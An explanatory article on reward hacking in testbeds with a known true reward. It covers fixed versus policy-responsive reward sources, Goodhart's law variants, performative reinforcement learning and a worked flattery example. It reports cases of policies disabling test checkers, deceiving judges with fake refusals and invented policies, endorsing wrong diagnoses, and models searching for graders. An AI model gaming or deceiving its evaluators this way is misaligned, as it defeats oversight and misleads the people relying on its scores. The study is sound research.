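# Reward sources that respond to the policy in testbeds with a known true reward

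## What stays fixed in a testbed with a known true reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a procedure scores what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward, and the system being trained is called the policy. A policy maps situations to actions or, in a language model, prompts to responses. The method works as intended only if the reward measures what the designers want, and for many tasks nobody has such a measure. Designers therefore train on a proxy reward, which they hope tracks the true reward, the quantity they care about. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or reduce it.

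This damage is hard to measure outside the laboratory, because a designer who could easily compute the true reward would have trained on it. Some experiments therefore use a task whose true reward the experimenter can compute, but train the policy on a flawed proxy and use the true reward only for scoring. In such a known-true-reward testbed, the experimenter can plot both rewards and detect reward hacking where the curves diverge.

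In most of these testbeds, the reward source (whatever produces the proxy reward) does not change during training. Developers who train language models on human judgements often use sources that can change. Separating human feedback into its components is the easiest way to see how much the usual experiments keep fixed.

### Truth, labeller and reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher ratings.

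The standard reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It uses only the record of what people chose, so it doesn't change what they want.

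RLHF therefore has three layers. The truth is what the designers want from the policy. The labeller, also called the rater, is the person or model whose judgements are recorded. The learned reward model is trained to imitate those judgements and supplies the policy's reward. Errors can enter between any two adjacent layers. A labeller may prefer a response that only looks right, as happened when people gave feedback on videos of a robotic hand and the hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model may also learn the wrong pattern from accurate judgements. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

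In deployment, the reward model is the layer that changes most visibly, because developers refit it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF as a loop. At each iteration, the current policy produces two answers to a new prompt, a labeller picks one, the pair joins a growing dataset, and a reward model fitted to the whole dataset supplies the reward for the next policy update. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares a periodic variant, which gathers 400 batches of choices from one policy before training the next, with an algorithm that updates the policy and the reward model a little as each choice arrives. In both cases, the policy's earlier answers become part of the data that determines how a reward model scores its later ones.

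Labellers can change too. People who rate thousands of responses may come to like a style or trust a confident tone, and a developer may retrain or replace a model that rates them. The true reward is supposed to stay fixed, but that is also an assumption. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. Giving people the drug could be easier for a system that aims to satisfy human preferences than satisfying the preferences they had before.

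A reward source is policy-responsive if what the policy has done affects how the source later scores the same output. One can check this by scoring the same response before and after training. If the policy's behaviour in between could not have affected the second score, the source is fixed, however complex it is.

### A gold model in place of people

The standard example of a fixed source is a study from OpenAI by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how far one can optimise a language model against a learned reward model before the results get worse. Using human raters would have been very expensive, because estimating how often people prefer one response to another takes many labels, the effects are small, and a curve needs measurements along its whole length. So the researchers replaced the raters with an existing 6-billion-parameter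 reward model and defined its scores as the truth. This kind of model is still called the gold reward model.

A policy then generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters, against these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

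They applied two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To put the amount of optimisation on an axis they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, between the optimised policy and the initial one. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward $R$ followed

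$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Both curves climb and then fall. For best-of-$n$ the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes it come earlier and lower. Past the peak the proxy reward goes on rising while the gold reward drops, which is the pattern known as over-optimisation. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

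The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the fit did more than describe the data used to choose it. Scoring that many responses with a gold model takes only computation. The gold model also stayed fixed, which made the result easier to interpret. If it had changed during training, a falling curve could have meant either that the policy had gotten worse or that the gold model had started scoring more strictly.

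The true reward, the labeller and each proxy reward model all stayed fixed during optimisation in this design. The gold model served as both the true reward and the labeller, so its labels were always correct and no response could persuade the labeller to misjudge it. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because it excludes mismatches between what labellers choose and what people intend. They also caution that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the synthetic setting to carry over to real raters. They analysed in theory how periodically refitting the proxy might change the curve, but left the experiment to others.

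### Formulas and editable tests

Other testbeds use neither a labeller nor a learned model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote both the true and proxy rewards by hand. They used four simulators, covering road traffic, epidemic response, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid, and built nine proxies that put the wrong weight on something, measured the wrong quantity, or covered too small a part of the system.

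One proxy replaced commute time with average speed. In the simulation, a policy controls a car merging from a ramp onto a highway with simulated human drivers. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room for the car, but average commute time also rose because the stopped car never arrived. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly as the networks grew.

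Pan and colleagues varied the agent's network size, training length, action precision and observation quality, but kept the reward formulas fixed. Other parts of the simulators do respond to the policy. Simulated drivers brake for the car in front, and infections rise or fall with the regulations in force. The reward source does not respond, so a given stretch of traffic earns the same proxy reward whether it occurs in the first hour of training or the last.

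Coding tasks are harder to classify because the policy can sometimes rewrite the test that grades it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a small testbed built around this loophole. The model must combine a handful of numbers arithmetically, using each exactly once, to make a target number. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code returns True after any edits the model has made. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. The model can therefore earn the proxy reward without the true reward by making the checker return True for every answer or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

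Khalifa and colleagues chose the game because in ordinary mathematics problems, matching the answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, while realistic coding environments have loopholes but no exact, easily computed measure of success. In their main runs, they trained on the proxy plus a small reward for correct formatting and used the true reward only for monitoring. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the loophole. In other runs, they first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which had cheated, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned the exploit without this fine-tuning, now passed the test without solving the problem in 96% of its final evaluations, almost always by disabling the checker.

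A true reward that is easy to compute can also be used for training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reuses the testbed and adds a comparison policy trained directly on the true reward, which helps separate the harm done by the proxy from the difficulty of the task.

Rewriting a checker does not make the reward source policy-responsive, although it is tampering with an evaluator in the everyday sense. Each problem has its own pair of files, so disabling the checker on one problem does not affect the next. The edited checker is part of the output, and the rule for scoring outputs (run the submitted files and give a reward of 1 if they pass) stays the same. The hacks in Countdown-Code are also overt and finished within a single turn, as Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge.

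A fixed rule can imitate a rater who likes being agreed with. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes a medical chat task in which patients' questions suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. A response earns 1.0 if it is consistent with a physician's reference answer, 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, and 0 otherwise. Another language model with a fixed prompt judges consistency. The policy learns to endorse wrong diagnoses, much as it might with a real rater. But the reward for wrongly agreeing stays at 0.5 however often the policy does it, whereas a real rater might become easier to sway over time or might notice what the policy is doing.

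### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, so the top scorers are worse than they look. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims makes the measure fail, although authors disagree about how much this category covers.

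Gao and colleagues interpret their curves in these terms. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward. This is half a point if the two variances are equal, and it is always more than zero. Regressional Goodhart of this simple kind therefore makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's responses drift away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they judged the models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. Nothing the policies wrote during optimisation could change how the proxy or the gold model would score the next response.

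## Whether the fixed reward explains the missing adversarial failures

The fixed reward source is an obvious possible explanation for the absence of adversarial Goodhart in these testbeds, because a policy cannot change how the source will score it. Gao and colleagues instead attributed the absence to the weakness of their models. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition suggests a third explanation. It requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure, and a policy trained only on the proxy may have no goals of its own.

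Each explanation calls for a different experiment. If adversarial failures are missing because the policy was too weak, the experimenter can rerun the old design with a stronger one. If they are missing because the reward source is fixed, a stronger policy will change nothing, and the experimenter has to build a source that responds to the policy. If they are missing because the policy has no separate goal, both experiments could fail to produce them.

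### Policies too weak to manipulate a proxy

Gao and colleagues use "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought it plausible that systems later than their GPT-3 models would do this. Their fitted curves might then stop holding, perhaps through an abrupt phase change that couldn't be predicted from trends among weaker models.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant give theoretical reasons to expect the four forms of Goodhart's law to appear roughly in order as optimisation gets stronger, with the adversarial form last. A rich enough space of possible policies will contain some that are adversarial, but only a powerful search will find them. An adversary also has a reason to behave well until testing is over. If this argument is right, an experimenter might see no adversarial failures in weak models, because they can't manipulate the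 proxy, or in strong ones, because they are waiting for testing to end.

The one direct check in the 2022 study gives this explanation little support. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Exploitation didn't grow with size between these two policies, but the comparison can't rule out a threshold above 6 billion parameters where it would.

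Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to derive such a threshold. In their model an agent divides a budget of effort $B$ among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluator covers only some of them. An agent that merely shifts effort towards the covered dimensions is in what they call the Goodhart regime. In the Campbell regime it also spends an amount $m$ on making its outputs harder to evaluate. This reduces the number of dimensions covered from $K_0$ to

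$$K(m) = K_0 - h(m),$$

where $h$ describes how well the manipulation works, and leaves $B - m$ for the task itself. When the budget is small, the first units of effort on the task are worth more than anything manipulation could bring. As the budget grows, extra work on the task brings less and less, while the payoff from manipulation rises. At some budget $B^*$ manipulation starts to pay. Just above that point, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off.

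Wang and Huang call this a conjecture. They have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation changes sign only once, and they assume that evaluation coverage doesn't grow as agents become more capable. In their model, an agent in the Campbell regime writes outputs that the evaluator misjudges, without tampering with the evaluator's code. The evaluator may give such an output the same wrong score every time, so the reward source can be fixed. If capability determines whether a policy manipulates its reward source, then a strong enough policy should manipulate a fixed source too.

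### Changing a source and deceiving it

The argument for blaming the fixed source is simple. If the source gives output $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$ at every point in training, then training raises the average

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Suppose two responses earn the same score today, but one of them would also make a human rater easier to please next week. With a fixed source there is no such rater, the two responses contribute equally to $J$, and training has no reason to prefer either. Influence can only matter if the score depends on something that past outputs can alter, such as a reward model's weights or a rater's opinions. More capability doesn't help a policy to do something that its environment makes impossible.

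Even a simple reward formula is fixed only if the agent's actions can't change the memory that stores it. In one gridworld, an agent rewarded for delivering diamonds can switch its reward function to reward rocks instead. If the agent can't change the formula, the argument holds at every level of capability, but only for manipulation that changes the source. An agent could still deceive a source whose rules never change by giving it false information.

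Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed the gold-model design, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They then kept the smaller judges fixed and trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against them. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

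Policies trained with the direct-scoring judges showed the usual over-optimisation, in which the proxy score rises while the gold score falls. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Training with the reasoning judges would therefore look successful on a plot of the proxy and gold scores.

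A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B produced very different outputs. When asked for an essay on habits worth changing to become successful, it refused, wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a platform policy forbidding such essays. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and adding rules against this one didn't help.

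The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and marked the other response down.

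An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore deceived a fixed judge with about fifteen times as many parameters. So adversarial behaviour doesn't need a responsive source, unless it is defined as changing the source. The result also weakens the capability explanation, although Llama-3.1-8B is much better than a GPT-3 model of similar size, so a capability threshold could lie between them. Long training wasn't sufficient for adversarial behaviour. Policies trained from two other base models did less well, and when the reasoning judges had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the policies showed only ordinary over-optimisation. This is probably because an attack on the small judge carried over to the gold judge only when the two shared a weakness.

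One could still call this extremal Goodhart, because refusals with invented policies attached lie far outside the judges' training data, but that label is incomplete. The false end marker and the self-assessment don't help the person who asked for an essay. They raise the score because the judge treats them as information about how to grade. Liu and colleagues found adversarial Goodhart if "actively manipulates" describes what an output does to its evaluator. If the term requires the policy to have planned the deception, their results don't settle the question, because trial and error could have produced the same text.

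Their experiment also shows how adversarial failures can go unnoticed. The policy deceived the gold judge too, which the experiment used as its definition of truth, so an experimenter who looked only for diverging curves would have missed the failure.

### Where a second goal comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cares about a goal $G_R$ but can only select on a metric $M_R$. They call a failure causal if the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the goal and the metric, and adversarial if another agent with different goals breaks it. The same act can cause either kind of failure. If a teacher changes students' grades, the failure is causal when the teacher is the regulator and adversarial when the teacher is an agent regulated by someone else.

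Their first adversarial case is named after Campbell's law, the observation that people corrupt a social indicator once decisions depend on it. The simple model is

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X,$$

where $X$ is the part of the regulator's metric that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal, $G_A$ is the agent's goal, and $M_A$ is the metric on which the agent selects. The agent moves first, knowing what $M_R$ will be. Selecting for high $M_A$ keeps states in which $G_A$ and $X$ are both high or both strongly negative. The regulator then selects for high $M_R$, which removes most of the states with negative $X$. The states that remain tend to have a high $G_A$, so the regulator's own selection has served the agent.

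If $G_A$ and $X$ are independent, the covariance of $G_A$ and $M_A$ is $\mathrm{Var}(G_A)\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, which is zero when $X$ averages zero. Selecting states with high $M_R$ raises the average of $X$ and makes the covariance positive. If $G_R$, $G_A$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables, about 8% of states have an $M_R$ of at least 2. The correlation between $G_A$ and $M_A$ is about 0.87 among those states, compared with zero over all states.

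The regulator's formula never changes in this model, and the agent benefits from knowing it in advance. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a real case from electricity markets, some of which set production and prices by an optimisation procedure with known criteria. Because Enron knew the procedure, it could schedule maintenance, legally, to move prices in its own favour. A fixed source may therefore make some adversarial failures easier.

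The remaining cases are cobra effects, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Here the regulator gives the agent an incentive, which changes the agent's goal from $G_{A_0}$ to

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R.$$

In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent selects so hard on the metric that it causes regressional or extremal failures.

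This is close to a description of reinforcement learning, which adds the proxy reward $M_R$ to whatever tendencies $G_{A_0}$ the policy had at the start. The Countdown-Code models that disabled their checker changed something that an ordinary grader relies on staying constant, which is a normal cobra effect. The falling gold scores in the 2022 experiments fit a non-causal cobra effect. On the broad definition, much of the reward hacking recorded in testbeds with a known true reward is adversarial Goodhart. It is missing only in the narrower sense of Gao and colleagues, which requires the policy to actively manipulate the proxy.

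The meaning of "adversarial" remains unsettled. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses it for any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective, such as a coding agent that reads the verifier's source code to extract the expected outputs. The paper classifies hollow implementations as extremal, and solutions that satisfy the wording of a task but violate its intent as causal.

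One can also draw the line by causal structure. Write $U^*$ for the true objective, $U$ for the proxy, and $W$ for anything else that affects the proxy, such as the parameters of the reward function or the record of human feedback:

$$U^* \rightarrow U \leftarrow W.$$

An agent that acts on $W$ raises $U$ without affecting $U^*$, which is causal Goodhart. The adversarial category then covers only agents that exploit the proxy to serve another goal. The standard example is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a goal it will pursue later. Under this scheme, a policy that wins over its rater to get more reward is still causal Goodhart, and a responsive reward source alone would never produce adversarial Goodhart. The categories overlap in practice, because an adversary can exploit any gap between $U$ and $U^*$, including regressional and extremal ones.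 In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant consider classifying the manipulation of people's preferences as extremal, causal, or a fifth type, but they don't choose one.

*(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* faults the original framing for relying too much on an agent and a regulator, and lists five ways in which several agents can cause failures. Three of them involve an opponent and a victim. Treating the reward source as the victim helps to show which of these failures a fixed source excludes. In adversarial misalignment, the opponent looks for situations that the victim's model handles badly, as a chess engine chooses openings in which the other player is weakest. This can happen even if the victim is fixed. In input spoofing, the opponent puts false or selected evidence into the data from which the victim learns, for example by posting fake reviews. In goal co-option,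 the opponent may rewrite the victim's goal directly. Neither input spoofing nor goal co-option can work on a source that has stopped learning and that nobody can edit.

### Capability and responsiveness taken separately

A table helps separate the two explanations. "Weak" here means the policy has little or no general knowledge about evaluators.

| | Weak policy | More capable policy |
|---|---|---|
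| Fixed source | Gao and colleagues: the gold score falls, with no sign of active manipulation | Liu and colleagues: the policy deceives the training judge and the gold judge but changes neither |
| Policy-responsive source | A tabular learner rigs its own reward; refitting with an incorruptible labeller corrects the reward model's errors | Deployed language models with refitted reward models and human raters: the policy could deceive or change the source, but nobody can compute the true reward exactly |

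The tabular learner stores little more than an estimated value for each action in each situation, yet it can learn to rig a reward-learning process that its actions affect. A policy therefore doesn't need to be capable to change its reward source. It needs only enough exploration to find an action that shifts later rewards, and a training signal that credits the action for that shift.

A reward source that responds to the policy can produce adversarial failures only if the policy can turn the response to its advantage. Refitting a reward model makes it respond to what the policy wrote, but if the labeller cannot be misled, fresh labels tend to correct the errors that the policy has been exploiting, so refitting should improve the true reward.

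Llama-3.1-8B appears among the more capable policies, although it is small by the standards of 2026. Moving it to the other column would strengthen the case against the fixed-source explanation for deception, because even a weak policy would then have deceived a fixed judge.

The fixed reward therefore explains why one kind of adversarial failure is missing, the kind in which a policy changes how it is scored later. Testbeds with fixed reward sources will miss these failures however strong the policy is. But the fixed reward doesn't explain why a policy fails to deceive a fixed source. Comparing the 2022 experiments with deployed systems can't settle the question, because they differ in both the capability of the policy and the responsiveness of the reward source. A fair test would train the same policy twice, once with a frozen reward source and once with one that responds to the policy.

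### The capability explanation in 2026

Recent models contain far more information about evaluators than the policies of 2022 did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, tracked OpenAI's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no environments of that kind. Reasoning about rewards, graders and monitors also became more common on engineering tasks. In one test the model wrote that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. In another it wrote about whether hidden tests would reveal how it had got round the requirements.

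*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that o3-lineage models with access to a command line sometimes went further and searched for traces of a grader. In evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, they did this in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and more often late in training than early.

Written reasoning alone can't show that beliefs about a grader affect behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one set of documents, graders reward some feature $f$ of a program, such as a particular way of writing loops, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then measured

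$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code shows the feature, $G$ is what the grader supposedly rewards, and $D$ is what the developer supposedly prefers. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The gap grew from early to late checkpoints of an o3 training run, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint behaved honestly also depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

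Other developers see related signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of which does not appear in the model's written reasoning. It also finds that awareness of the grader increases during training.

These results make it hard to apply the 2022 explanation to current models. A system that can guess how its grader works, search for it and adjust its behaviour accordingly has much of what an adversarial strategy requires. However, a model that produces whatever it thinks the grader rewards doesn't change the reward source, because the scoring rule stays the same. A model also may not use what it knows. Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very little successful reward hacking in o3's training environments over the same period. If a current model doesn't change a fixed reward source, the lack of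 any opportunity is enough to explain why, whatever the model's capability.

Capability may still limit manipulation that requires planning over many interactions, and nobody has located the threshold that Wang and Huang conjecture. The question of a separate goal is harder to resolve with the present evidence. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The second model would be the patient adversary that Demski and Garrabrant describe, and it could behave identically to the first while grading continues.

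## Choosing what responds to the policy and whether influence pays

An experimenter building a reward source that responds to the policy has to choose which layer changes, how quickly it changes, and whether training gives the policy credit for influence, meaning reward for the effect its actions have on later scoring. Credit for influence can make the difference between a modest loss of quality and a total one.

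### Which layer responds

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates three processes that can each raise a score without improving the work. In selection-induced concentration, a fixed procedure such as best-of-$n$ favours the highest-scoring outputs of a fixed generator. In fixed-evaluator adaptation, someone repeatedly revises a model's weights or prompt against a scorer that never changes. In co-adaptation, the scorer also changes in response to the model.

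Wahi describes a prompt adapting to a judge in a production system. One revision raised the share of outputs that passed the judge's check of their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the outputs now used vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. This is reward hacking, and it can happen with a fixed judge. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs are also reward hacking, while their best-of-$n$ runs are selection-induced concentration. Only co-adaptation needs a reward source that responds to the policy.

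Wahi describes co-adaptation as a cycle in which the policy exploits the evaluator, people fix the evaluator, and the policy adapts to the fix. But a rater who gradually comes to enjoy flattery is also responding to the policy, without fixing any errors. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether a response will correct the reward source's errors or add to them, which depends partly on the layer.

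Refitting a reward model corrects its errors only if the new labels are good. If the rater has changed, the refitted model will accurately learn the changed judgements. Evaluation criteria, such as a grading rubric or a set of tests, change when somebody edits them, so they tend to change abruptly, often after someone has noticed an exploit.

The simplest design lets one layer respond and holds the others fixed, so any change in scoring must come from that layer. The true reward must stay fixed too, which is difficult if the experiment is about changing human preferences. Holding a layer fixed requires more than freezing a model's weights. Wahi notes that a tuned selection setting, a revised judge prompt or an exploit saved in shared memory can also carry information from one use to the next, so a frozen control has to reset all of these.

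### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced the mathematical theory of policies that change their own environment, with examples such as recommender systems, which change how people use a platform. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the performative version, the reward $r_\pi(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $P_\pi$ both depend on the deployed policy $\pi$. If only the rater responds to the policy, only $r_\pi$ changes.

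It helps to separate the policy that acts from the policy to which the environment has responded. Let

$$V(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{\pi'}(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

be the total reward that $\pi$ collects in the environment that $\pi'$ induced. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable, and a policy $\pi_O$ performatively optimal, if

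$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi_S), \qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi).$$

A policy is stable if, with the raters it has produced, it scores at least as well as any other policy would. A policy is optimal if it scores best when each policy is scored by the raters that policy would produce. Choosing an optimal policy therefore includes choosing what reward to induce.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ gives a reward of $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and $b$ gives $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$, for a small positive $\epsilon$. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always plays $b$ and gets $\tfrac12$ per step. But playing $a$ some of the time raises the reward for $b$. The average reward is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta - 2\epsilon\theta^2$,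 which peaks at $\theta = \tfrac14$ with a value of $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$. The optimal policy accepts a slightly lower reward on a quarter of its moves to raise the reward on the rest.

In this literature, the reward is usually what the designer wants, so performative optimality is the goal. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, treat stable policies as second best, the most that earlier algorithms could achieve. In a testbed with a known true reward, however, $r_\pi$ is only a proxy. The performatively optimal policy maximizes proxy reward, partly by changing how it is scored, and may be the worst policy by the true reward.

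### A worked example with flattery

In an invented example, a policy chooses an amount of flattery $a$ between 0 and 1. Flattery takes the place of useful content, so true quality is $1 - a^2$. A rater gives the score

$$s(a, a') = 1 - a^2 + 0.2a + 1.5\,a'a,$$

where $a'$ is the amount of flattery the rater has come to expect from past outputs. A rater with no exposure likes flattery a little, and exposure makes it more welcome.

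With a frozen rater, $a'$ stays at 0. The slope of the score is $0.2 - 2a$, so the score is highest at $a = 0.1$. Quality there is 0.99, so the policy has exploited a small flaw in the rater with very little loss of quality.

Now let the rater respond between rounds of training. In each round, the policy is the best response to the rater as that rater currently is, and the rater then gets used to the new amount of flattery. Setting the slope to zero gives

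$$a = 0.1 + 0.75\,a'.$$

Flattery rises from 0.1 to 0.175, then to 0.231, and approaches 0.4, where the best response to the rater is the amount of flattery the rater already expects. This is the performatively stable policy, with a score of 1.16 and a quality of 0.84. Each round of training treats the rater as fixed, so the policy is never rewarded for changing the rater. The drift comes from repeating these rounds.

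With full credit for influence, training takes into account that the rater will get used to whatever the policy does. Replacing $a'$ with $a$ gives

$$s(a, a) = 1 + 0.2a + 0.5a^2,$$

which rises all the way to $a = 1$. The score is now 1.7 and the quality is 0. This performatively optimal policy isn't stable. If training stopped giving credit for influence at that point, the best response to a rater with $a' = 1$ would be 0.85, and later rounds would bring flattery back down towards 0.4.

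The experiment therefore needs three runs: one with a frozen rater, one with a responsive rater but no credit for influence, and one with a responsive rater and full credit. Quality falls by 0.99 between the first and the third. The second shows that drift alone accounts for 0.15 of this, and the remaining 0.84 appears only when the policy is rewarded for influencing the rater.

### When repeated retraining settles down

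Flattery settles at 0.4 because each round's change is three quarters of the previous one. The theory that generalises this condition began with *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studied predictive models that change the data they will later be trained on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the main theorem that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the data respond weakly enough relative to the curvature of the training loss. In the flattery example, the rater's response contributes 1.5 and the curvature is 2, so their ratio is 0.75, which is below 1.

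Reinforcement learning needs a more complicated condition, because a policy can also change which states it reaches. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d$, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. They assume that the reward changes by at most $\epsilon_r$ times the change in $d$, and the transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_p$ times that change. They also subtract a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2$ from the total reward, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few actions and states. With $S$ states, retraining converges to a stable solution of this penalised problem if

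$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Under further assumptions, Mandal and colleagues prove similar results for a learner that takes one small gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem, and for one that sees only a finite sample of behaviour. If the environment becomes less sensitive to the policy, the penalty can shrink too, and the solution approaches a policy that is both stable and optimal for the original reward.

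The condition is far too strict to use as a design rule. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a response only in the reward, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 7.6 million times $\epsilon_r$. The condition is only sufficient, so retraining may converge without it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to environments with very many states described by fewer features, and its guarantee depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

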